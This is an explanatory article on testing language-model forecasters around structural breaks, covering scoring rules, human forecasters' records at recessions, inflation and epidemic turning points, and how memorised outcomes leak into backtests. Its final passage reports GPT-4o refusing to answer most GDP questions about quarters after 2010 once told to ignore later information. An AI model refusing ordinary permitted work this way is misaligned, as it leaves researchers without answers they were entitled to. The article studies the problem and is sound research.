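# Evaluating language model forecasters around structural breaks without data leakage

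## What are structural breaks, forecast scores and data leakage?

A language model forecaster is a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that people ask for the probability of a future event or the likely range of a future number. Several studies have suggested that such forecasters already rival humans. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) urge caution about that conclusion in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, because tests of forecasting go wrong in ways that are hard to see. Forecasters are hardest to test around a structural break, which is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Relations estimated on earlier data no longer hold after the break, and the text used to train these models contains many accounts of the famous breaks of the past.

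Suppose someone asks a current model to estimate, as if it were late 2019, how likely US output is to shrink in the second quarter of 2020. The Philadelphia Fed (2019), a regional central bank, put that question to the panel of its quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters at the time, and the average answer was 20.8%. Output then collapsed as the pandemic closed shops and offices. A model that answers 97% looks far better than the panel, but its answer may come only from memory, because its training text contains many accounts of the lockdowns.

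Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found a model doing this. They gave Llama 2, a model from Meta, transcripts of calls between companies and their investors from September to November 2019, and asked it for each company's risks in 2020. The string "COVID-19", which did not yet exist on the dates of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the outputs. That anachronism is easy to spot, but one output, about the video-call company Zoom, also mentioned rising competition as "more companies shift to remote work". A sharp analyst could have written that in 2019, so nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether it reflects foresight or hindsight.

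### Breaks, turning points, surprises and rare events

People often confuse structural breaks, turning points, surprise outcomes and rare events. A turning point is the date at which a series changes direction, such as the start of a recession or the peak of an epidemic. A surprise outcome is one to which the crowd gave a low probability beforehand. The crowd forecast is the probability on a prediction market or forecasting platform at the time of the question. A rare event is one with a low long-run frequency.

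A recession can start without a structural break. For example, if an economy's quarterly growth always comes from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, growth is negative in about 16% of quarters. If the quarters are also independent, both quarters in a given consecutive pair are negative about one time in forty. Two negative quarters in a row count as a recession by the common rule of thumb, even though the distribution has not changed.

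Measles data also show that a series can have many turning points without a structural break. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used weekly case counts from American states for the 35 seasons between 1928 and 1962. Each year, cases rose from a late-summer trough, peaked and fell under the natural dynamics of the disease. The break came with the vaccine, which the United States licensed in March 1963, and Merrill and colleagues end their sample before then to exclude it. The break need not have surprised forecasters, because anyone who knew about the licence had good reason to expect the old seasonal pattern to fail.

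The other combinations also occur. If an economy's trend growth drops from 3% to 1%, output keeps rising, so there is a break but no turning point in the level of output. Unlikely outcomes sometimes happen without a break, since about one in ten of the outcomes to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 10% will happen. Rare events can also be predictable, such as a total solar eclipse over a given city, which astronomers can forecast.

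The 2020 recession was a rare and surprising turning point. The NBER, the private research body that keeps the accepted chronology of US recessions, dated the peak to February 2020 in its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020). The expansion before it had lasted 128 months, the longest in a record that begins in 1854. In February, forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) lowered their estimate of the chance that the economy would shrink in the first quarter from 18.1% to 12.5%.

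Whether 2020 was also a structural break depends on which relation you look at. GDP was growing again by the third quarter, but working from home never fell back to its 2019 level. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) describes a similar split in Britain's slump after 2008, when forecasts of GDP failed badly, unemployment stayed easy to forecast, and the link between the two seems to have changed.

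### What a shift in the mean does to a forecast

David Hendry, an Oxford econometrician who co-wrote that overview, has long argued that structural breaks are a main cause of forecast failure, meaning forecasts much worse than a model's past record would suggest. In a stable world, a model that leaves out relevant variables will forecast about as badly as it fitted the past, so its users can expect its errors, and those errors don't count as forecast failure.

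Castle and colleagues show the difference with a simple equation. Let the outcome be

yₜ = θ + β(zₜ₋₁ − κ) + εₜ

where θ is the long-run mean of y, z is some predictor with mean κ, and ε is noise. If β and κ change while θ stays put, the errors get bigger but still average zero. If θ moves to a new value θ*, every later forecast misses by θ* − θ on average, and goes on missing until somebody changes the model's estimate of the mean. This kind of break is a location shift.

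A made-up series of quarterly growth rates has a mean of 3 percent for five quarters and 1 percent for the next five, with the same noise in both halves. One forecaster always predicts the old mean of 3 percent, and the other repeats the last observed value.

| Quarter | Outcome | Old-mean forecast | Error | Last-value forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 3.4 | −0.7 |
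| 3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | +0.2 | 2.7 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | +0.2 | 2.5 | +0.7 |
| 6 (break) | 1.4 | 3.0 | −1.6 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 3.0 | −2.3 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −1.8 | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −1.8 | 0.5 | +0.7 |

Before the break, the errors from forecasting the old mean scatter around zero. Afterwards, all five errors are negative and average −2.0, exactly the size of the shift. Re-estimating the mean as data arrive reduces these errors only slowly. With forty earlier quarters averaging 3 in the sample, the estimate five quarters after the break is still about 2.8.

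The last-value forecaster recovers after one bad miss, but its errors in the calm quarters 2 to 5 are about twice as large as the other forecaster's. Castle and colleagues describe such adaptive methods as insurance. Neither forecaster predicts the break, and numbers from before quarter 6 could not have helped them do so. Text might help, because a newspaper can report a new vaccine or a coming change of law before any series moves. This is a good part of why people hope language models will help at breaks.

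Statisticians can confirm a break once it has happened. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, fits one regression to the whole sample and a separate one on each side of a suspected date, then asks whether splitting the sample reduces the squared errors by more than chance would. With S for the sum of squared errors from the single regression, S₁ and S₂ for those from the two halves, k for the number of coefficients and n for the number of observations:

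F = ((S − S₁ − S₂) / k) / ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k))

In the table, S is 11.16, S₁ and S₂ are 0.58 each, k is 1 and n is 10, so F is about 69. The threshold for significance at the usual 5% level is roughly 5.3. The test needs a candidate date, though later tests search over all dates. It also needs observations on both sides of that date, so it can detect a break only after it has happened.

### How a language model states a forecast

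A language model generates text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Researchers use this process to produce forecasts in several ways.

The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for a number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, had nine models state a probability for each question, ran every question three times and averaged the results. Researchers can also use the model's word probabilities instead of a written answer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, pose a question with three permitted one-word answers (up, down or unknown) and read the probability the model assigns to each word at the point where its answer would begin.

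For a quantity such as an interest rate, *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) samples 100 answers to the same prompt, with the randomness setting high enough for the answers to differ, and uses their histogram as the forecast distribution. Merrill and colleagues instead ask the model for five quantiles, at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. The 10% quantile is the value below which the model assigns the outcome a 10% chance of falling. Connecting the five points with straight lines gives an approximate distribution.

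These methods can disagree. The spread of 100 sampled answers measures how much the output varies from run to run, which is not the same as uncertainty about the world. A model could answer "5.0%" in all 100 samples but give a range from 3% to 6% when asked for quantiles.

### How to score it

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply, so about 20% of the events to which it gives a 20% probability should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. Someone who answers every recession question with the historical frequency of recessions may be perfectly calibrated without giving any indication of when the next recession will start.

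The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. For a stated probability p and an outcome y, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, it is

Brier = (p − y)²

and lower is better. The panel's 20.8% for a fall in output in the second quarter of 2020 scores (0.208 − 1)² ≈ 0.63. Had output grown, the same forecast would have scored 0.208² ≈ 0.04. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time, so on this one question the experts did much worse than a coin. The model that answers 97% scores 0.0009.

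The 20.8% forecast may still have been sensible. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real belief. One outcome is weak evidence of whether that belief was sensible, so forecasters need to be scored over many questions.

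Quantile forecasts need a different measure. The pinball loss of a forecast x for the quantile at level τ is

τ(y − x) if y is at or above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x.

Suppose a forecaster sets the 90% quantile of growth at 5. If growth turns out to be 3, the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If it turns out to be 7, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Outcomes should exceed that quantile only one time in ten, so the loss per point is nine times as large for outcomes above it as for outcomes below it.

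The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole distribution. With F(z) for the probability that the forecast gives to outcomes at or below z, and I(z ≥ y) equal to 1 when z is at or above the actual outcome and 0 otherwise,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − I(z ≥ y))² dz.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at or below z?" over every possible z. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. It is in the units of the series, and lower is better. For a forecast that names a single value, it equals the absolute error.

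In quarter 6 of the table, the old-mean forecaster, who put all the probability on 3.0, gets a CRPS of 1.6. A forecaster who suspected a break and put half the probability on 1 and half on 3 gets 0.5. In quarter 1, which has no break, the old-mean forecaster does better, scoring 0.4 against 0.9. Scoring only the quarters with breaks would therefore overrate a forecaster who always predicts a break.

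The Brier score for a single yes/no question doesn't reflect a forecaster's whole distribution. Two forecasters who both give a 10% chance of negative growth get the same score, even if one expects 3% growth otherwise and the other expects 30%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can differ between them because it is computed from the whole distribution.

### Which date the forecaster stands on

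All these scores assume that the forecaster did not know the outcome, which for a language model depends on two dates. The as-of date is the latest date from which the forecaster may use information. The training cutoff is the date when the model's training data is supposed to end, though Paleka and colleagues warn that published cutoffs are only a guideline.

As-of dates need care with recessions, because a recession can be declared months after it begins. The NBER did not announce until 8 June 2020 that the economy had peaked in February. A forecaster with an as-of date in late April could legitimately know that activity had collapsed, but not that the NBER had declared a recession.

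In a live test, researchers record forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, then wait for them. In a backtest, they pick a past "as-of" date and have the model forecast later events whose outcomes are already known. Economists have long backtested ordinary statistical models by re-estimating them at each past date on the data available then. Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model for each date, so they take the finished model and instruct it to answer as if the as-of date were today.

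In one example, Eliseev and Seleznev told Kimi-K2 that it was May 2005 and gave it three current statistics. They told it not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002, then asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006. The model reasoned from the Fed's behavior in the 1990s and answered 5.0%. The rate did reach 5% that month, but we can't tell from the answer whether the model worked it out or had memorized it.

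Temporal leakage is information from after the as-of date that reaches the forecaster and improves its score. Sarkar and Vafa split the outcome into the part that the permitted information can predict and a remainder, ε, that it cannot. A forecast that uses only the permitted information is uncorrelated with ε, so a forecast that correlates with ε must use other information.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that leakage can happen even if the exact question is not in the training data, because any text from after the as-of date that reflects the outcome can carry the answer. Their example is whether some country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. The model may simply recall the result if the question resolves before its cutoff, but has to reason if it resolves afterwards. They distinguish leakage from recency, the legitimate advantage that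 a model has on events close to its cutoff.

At a break ε is large, so knowing it in advance improves a forecast greatly. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) studied data that follow the same units over many years and found that the gain from temporal leakage can be much greater in a shock year such as 2009. People also write the most about breaks. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. For dates in 2020, the model put an average of about 88% of its probability on "up" or "down" rather than "unknown", the highest of any year. For dates after its cutoff, it put almost none there.

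Telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not fully remove the effect of data leakage. Li and colleagues compared questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs with questions that resolved after them, and found that this instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores.

Accuracy figures also don't reliably reveal leakage. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested estimates of current US growth, made using central-bank text, over 50 quarters. The comparison could reliably detect an advantage from leaked knowledge only if it cut forecast errors by roughly 9 to 13%, and the estimated advantages were a few percent. The test also excluded the second and third quarters of 2020, when the economy collapsed and then rebounded, and when memory would presumably have helped most.

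Live tests avoid these problems, but a structural break may not occur for years. A live test of recession forecasting that opened in July 2009 would have run for more than ten years before the first American recession. A backtest can immediately use all twelve American recessions that began between 1948 and 2020, but a current model's training data covers how each one turned out.

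## How well do human forecasters do at turning points?

Economists and epidemiologists publish dated forecasts, so readers can tell that the forecasters had not already seen the outcome. Their record is the standard that a language model has to beat at a turning point. People often say that accuracy collapses there, which can mean either that errors grow because the world has become harder to forecast, or that forecasters no longer beat a naive rule, such as repeating the last value. In the second case, their work adds nothing when people most need it. Errors grow at nearly every turning point that researchers have studied, but forecasters lose to naive rules much less consistently.

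### Recessions

Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), made the best-known count of missed recessions. He used Consensus Forecasts, a monthly publication that averages the growth forecasts of banks and other analysts in each country. He called the record of failure to predict recessions from 1989 to 1998 "virtually unblemished" in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (2000). His newspaper article *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (2000) reports that forecasters predicted two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year in advance. They had still not detected two-thirds of the recessions seven months before the start, and about a quarter of the forecasts still showed growth two months before the start.

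An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, extended the count to 63 countries and the years 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, which gave them 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years. (The American downturn of 2001 doesn't count on this definition, because output grew over the year as a whole.)

| Date of consensus forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (percentage points) |
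|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.01 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.41 |

A rule that never predicts a recession would be right in 1,153 of the 1,306 country-years. The consensus forecast was right in 1,150 when made in April of the year before, and in 1,149 when made in October of the year before. It beat the rule only in the year itself, with 1,210 correct calls in April and 1,238 in October. Economists therefore had no skill at calling recessions a year ahead, so no such skill could have collapsed at turning points. They could recognize a recession once it was under way, though in April they still badly underestimated its depth.

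Forecasters also make much larger errors in downturns. In The Economist's *GDP predictions are reliable only in the short term*, forecasts made 22 months ahead missed by 1.3 percentage points on average, no better than repeating the previous year's growth. In downturn years they missed by 3.7 points, about four times as much as in other years. Even the large global slump of 2009 went unforeseen a year earlier, when the consensus predicted none of the 49 recessions that occurred, as Loungani (2018) recalled on his blog. The record looks worse across a wider set of countries. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a count in which the IMF, by the spring of the downturn year, was projecting only 111 slumps, fewer than a quarter of those that happened.

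Counting missed recessions is somewhat unfair to forecasters. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a recession will usually still forecast positive growth, because growth is more likely, and the count records a miss if a recession follows. In late 2019, for example, the Philadelphia Fed's panel put the chance of a fall in output at 20.8%. But the panel's probabilities have not given much warning either. Smirnov and Avdeeva, in *Wishful Bias in Predicting US Recessions*, analyzed the panel's growth forecasts and recession probabilities and found that alarm signals usually appear only after the economy has peaked.

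Economists forecast the end of a recession far better than its start. Loungani and Trehan (2002), in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, compared forecasts of both for 26 industrialized countries. In April of the year before a recession, the consensus forecast overestimated growth by 3.5 percentage points on average, but it was off by only 0.1 points in April of the year before a recovery.

This success comes from assuming that a recession will last less than a year, which is usually right, and forecasting normal growth for the year after. In the British recession of 1991–92, forecasters predicted a normal 1992 throughout 1991 and did not realize until mid-1992 that the recession had continued into a second year. Their good record on recoveries is therefore weak evidence that they can predict turning points.

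### The inflation of 2021

US inflation surged in 2021 after nearly four decades of stability. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares forecasts from surveys and institutions with the outcome, a 6.9% rise in consumer prices over the year. In February 2021, the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was 2.5%. The Blue Chip panel of business economists expected 2.3% and the Congressional Budget Office 1.9%. In March, Federal Reserve policymakers, who use a slightly different price index, expected 2.4%. Firms did no better. In January, firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed expected their unit costs to rise by 2.2% over the next twelve months.

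Forecasters then followed the data upwards. The professional survey's median forecast reached 3.4% in May and 5.1% in August. Over the same months, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles widened from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points, probably because some panelists gave more weight to the new data than others.

Stevanović also averages each source's forecasts over all of 2021, which makes some of them look worse than they were. In December the Blue Chip figure was still only 4.6%, and nearly all its members agreed on it. They had seen most of the year's inflation by then, so they were probably forecasting the rise in the average price level from 2020 to 2021, which was 4.7%. The forecasts from early 2021 were far too low on either measure.

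Some households came closer. In the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations for February 2021, the median respondent over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, compared with 3.0% for respondents under 40. By mid-year the older group expected nearly 6% and the younger group less than 5%. Stevanović attributes the gap to memories of the 1970s, and also tested this idea with language models playing older and younger economists. But the older group had already expected about half a point more than the younger one before 2020, when inflation was low, so its greater accuracy in 2021 may partly reflect a standing tendency to expect higher inflation.

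A simple statistical model also came closer to actual inflation than the professionals' February forecasts did. Stevanović fitted an ARMA model, which predicts inflation from its last value and the last forecast error, to monthly data from 1960 to 2020, and it predicted about 3.5% for 2021. When he fitted the same model only to data from 1973 to 1980, it tracked the surge much more closely.

He argues that a forecaster in December 2020 could have chosen the 1970s, because supply chains were under pressure and oil prices were rising. He did make this kind of forecast himself in May 2021, when the surge was already under way. But the published test starts from December 2020, and a researcher in 2026 knows which decade to pick. One signal he cites is an index of supply-chain pressure that the New York Fed first published in January 2022, although most of the shipping and delivery data behind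 it were available earlier. Hindsight can therefore affect tests of ordinary statistical models too.

### Epidemic waves

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub offers a better test of whether accuracy collapses, because its organizers compared every team with the same naive baseline. From April 2020 the hub, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them into an ensemble. The baseline repeated the latest week's count, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. The organizers scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which builds on the pinball loss and approximates the CRPS.

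*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over the 79 weeks to October 2021. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's. Models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

The ensemble's worst four-week-ahead forecasts came in early December 2020, during the steep winter wave. Their average score was 111.7, about 60% worse than the baseline's average of 70.1 over the whole period. But the ensemble beat the baseline at four weeks ahead in every week of the study, so the baseline must have done even worse that week.

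COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts and found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at the state level. It used the estimated reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, to sort the weeks in each state into rising, peak, falling and low phases. The baseline always forecast a flat line, but it beat most teams in the rising and falling phases because it gave wider ranges. The ensemble still beat the baseline in all four phases.

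The stated uncertainty was much less reliable. Ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half of them during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In the last ensemble case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the range for most locations, even one week ahead.

At turning points, many teams extended the existing trend. Lopez and colleagues found that forecasts of a clear increase were most common in peak weeks, when the increase was about to end. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that Australian forecasts also tended to overshoot the peaks and undershoot the start of new waves.

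Combined models don't always beat the naive rule. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports a preregistered study. Over its two periods, from October 2020 to April 2021, the ensemble did not beat the naive rule when forecasting cases three and four weeks ahead. Most individual models had trouble beating it in autumn 2020, when governments were rapidly changing restrictions.

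Human judgment may help at turning points. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers a similar American forecasting project for influenza. Between October 2022 and January 2023, as hospital admissions rose sharply and peaked, only one entry's 95% ranges contained more than 80% of the outcomes, and that entry relied on human judgment. This is weak evidence, because the entry submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full-season comparison.

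### Superforecasters

Superforecasters, unlike most economists and epidemic modelers, are selected solely for their forecasting accuracy. From 2011 to 2014 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world politics. One competing group, the Good Judgment Project, picked the top 2% of its forecasters after the first year and trained them in probabilistic reasoning.

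Calibration Ledger's *Good Judgment Project Superforecasters*, a summary of the published results, lists average Brier scores of about 0.25 for superforecasters and 0.37 for a control group. The tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.5. On the scale that counts the error for only one outcome, the two averages are about 0.13 and 0.19.

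A good average score over many questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict abrupt change. Most questions about whether something dramatic will happen within a few months resolve "no", so a forecaster can score well on them by staying close to historical frequencies. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is more informative because it included questions on AI, where progress turned out to be much faster than participants expected. The tournament had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved.

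One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The forecasts for three AI benchmarks were also too low:

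| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold-medal level | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four misses all depended on the pace of AI progress, so they count as little more than one surprise, and even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes be surprised. Participants also sometimes expected too much change. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

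Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did better. The institute found weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and naive rules do well on those. We therefore can't infer from this result whether superforecasters would beat such rules at a structural break.

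Some forecasters anticipated Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Predicting a global catastrophe* reports that the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, rose above 50% on 18 January, more than a month before the attack, and was above 75% by 19 February, five days before. The paper's author recalls that superforecasters did similarly well but were a bit slower. A 75% forecast earns a Brier score of about 0.06 if the event happens.

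Good comparisons between forecasters are hard to find for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The platforms asked about different end dates, as *Ukraine warcasting*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out. The blog later scored a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities on 71 questions about 2022, including whether Russia would invade. But its *Who predicted 2022* ranks people on the whole contest, which doesn't show who was right about the invasion. The forecasting group Samotsvety lists a large winning bet on the invasion in its *Team achievements*, but groups that lost large bets had less reason to publish them.

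### Why forecasters miss turning points

Forecasters could miss a turning point because nobody could have foreseen it, because they update too slowly, or because they have reasons to stay near the consensus. An and colleagues discuss all three explanations without claiming to settle the matter. The explanations imply different predictions, and some of the evidence can distinguish between them.

Slow updating is the easiest to test, with a method that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 1987. If forecasters absorb news at once, nobody should be able to predict their next revision from their last one. An and colleagues therefore estimated

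later revision = α + β × earlier revision

for growth forecasts, where the earlier revision runs from October to April and the later one from April to the following October. Prompt updating implies that β is zero. They found 0.35, so a cut of one percentage point was typically followed by a further cut of about a third of a point. Economists do update too slowly.

We can also use that estimate to calculate roughly how much slow updating matters in recessions. Forecasters facing a recession year cut their growth forecasts by an average of 2.8 points between October and April, but were still 2.0 points too high. If they had immediately made the extra cut that their usual behavior implied, 0.35 × 2.8 or about 1 point, they would have removed half of the remaining error.

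Slow updating explains much less of the error a year ahead. Between April and October of the year before a recession, forecasters cut their forecasts by only 1 point, which left the forecasts 4.8 points too high. If the same β applies to that period, correcting for slow updating would have removed less than 0.4 points of that error.

An and colleagues also estimated β separately for recession years and could not distinguish it from zero. They conclude that forecasters were not slow in recessions. This result is hard to interpret because the test sorts years by outcome, and nobody knew in April which years would turn out to be recessions.

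The pandemic came close to testing whether forecasters lacked information. Several teams forecast both cases and deaths, with much the same incentives. Deaths follow cases by weeks, so teams could see a wave of deaths coming in the case counts, but they had no clear early signal for cases. In the two evaluations, 18 of 28 death models beat the baseline overall, but only 7 of 22 case models beat it at the state level. The teams and periods were not identical, but the early signal is the most natural explanation for the difference.

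However, it is hard to tell whether forecasters lacked information or failed to use it. Stevanović thinks the signs of inflation were there in early 2021 and forecasters failed to recognize them. But in March 2021, after the February forecasts, Congress passed a large stimulus law that added to the demand pushing prices up. An and colleagues tested whether crises explain the recession record by leaving out every recession that followed a currency or debt crisis. The remaining recessions were just as hard to forecast, but that rules out only one kind of unforeseeable shock as the explanation.

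Forecasters may miss turning points partly because they have a professional incentive to stay close to the consensus. Loungani and Trehan quote the private forecaster Gary Shilling, who told a magazine that "whistle-blowers are unemployable." They also cite a study of three countries, which found that individual forecasters' predictions moved strongly with the previous month's consensus. Forecasters might copy each other because they fear standing out, but they could also reasonably think that the others know something.

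Several findings suggest that career incentives are not the main cause. IMF economists have no clients to please, yet their errors have a correlation above 0.9 with those of private forecasters. Loungani cautions that the two groups read each other's work and both rely on government forecasts. Forecasters also miss booms, which a reluctance to deliver bad news can't explain, though a fear of standing out could. Even in December of a boom year, the consensus was about 1.5 percentage points below actual growth.

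Stevanović found that statistical and machine-learning models, which have no career incentives, also missed the inflation of 2021. The 2022 tournament rewarded accurate forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but its participants still underestimated AI.

Economists will also predict a recession when enough of their colleagues do. According to Econlib, an economics website, the consensus forecast was for an American recession in 2023, but none came. That mistake is more consistent with a wish to stay with the group than with a wish to cheer up clients. But economists could have made it independently after looking at the Federal Reserve's efforts to bring down inflation.

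## How do answers leak into a test on past events?

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks of later information through a model's memory from leaks through the material it receives with the question, such as search results or statistics. Researchers can also give away the answer through the questions they choose, even to a forecaster with no memory and no documents. Structural breaks make most of these leaks worse because they change what people write and search for, and which questions they later think to ask.

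### What models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested the memory of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, by giving it the name of a statistic and a date and asking for the value. The dates ran from January 1990 to February 2025.

| Statistic | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
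| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 share index, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |

The samples after the cutoff are small, with only six quarters of GDP. But no analyst given only the date could come within 0.6% of the index, on average, over 8,488 trading days. Leaving out the date does little to prevent leakage. Given a day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal without the date, GPT-4o named the right month and year for 90% of days before the cutoff and 21% of days after it.

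When GPT-4o recalled month-end share prices, its average error was 11% for the largest companies and 25% for the smallest. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall improves with the size of the model and with how often its training data covers the topic. That study tested references to scholarly papers, not economic history, but the share price errors fit the same pattern. If the pattern holds generally, models recall famous crises best, and larger models recall more of the obscure ones.

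A model can spoil a test even if it remembers past data only roughly. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for American statistics going back to the 1940s. It recalled unemployment and consumer prices well. It missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP growth but still tracked the business cycle. Recession forecasting tests mainly measure whether a model can predict that cycle, so the gaps in its recall of quarterly growth do little to prevent leakage.

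Newer models also remember outcomes better than details. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 prediction-market questions from 2023 and 2024. Recall was strongest for elections and economics. One model knew that the actress Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but gave the wrong date for the ceremony. A Brier score would not penalize that mistake, because it depends only on whether she won. Memory can also worsen scores, as the models did very badly on questions where they misremembered the outcome.

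Later events can even distort a model's estimate of conditions on the as-of date. Crane and colleagues asked a model for each quarter's GDP growth as first published and told it not to use data from later quarters. They then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus the professional forecast. In data from 1990 to 2024, leaving out 2020, each point of positive surprise in the next quarter went with an estimate about 0.16 points higher for the current one. Just before a slump, the model would therefore start from a lower estimate of current growth than people had at the time. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the relation appears only after they control for current growth, recent growth and the professional forecast.

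Memory can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. Many economists have a language model rate the tone of old news articles, then use the ratings in an ordinary statistical forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A reader at the time might have called it optimistic, but a model whose training data covers the 2008 crisis might rate it negative, which would leak information about the crisis into the forecast.

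Inflation forecasts show how much leakage could matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2023) backtested Google's PaLM over 2019 to 2023, a period that includes the inflation surge that professional forecasters missed. PaLM's errors were smaller than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years. But in *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected inflation forecasts from ChatGPT in real time and found them largely inaccurate and stale, although its forecasts for a simulated past were about as good as standard benchmarks. The two studies used different models and periods, so the second doesn't prove that PaLM had memorized the surge, but it does mean that PaLM's backtest is poor evidence of skill.

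### Telling a model to forget

The simplest defense is to tell the model to ignore everything after the as-of date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They checked whether each answer was on the same side of 2.5% as actual growth.

The result depended on where the instruction appeared. When it was only in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. When the instruction was also in the question, the model refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on nine of the other 13, or 69%.

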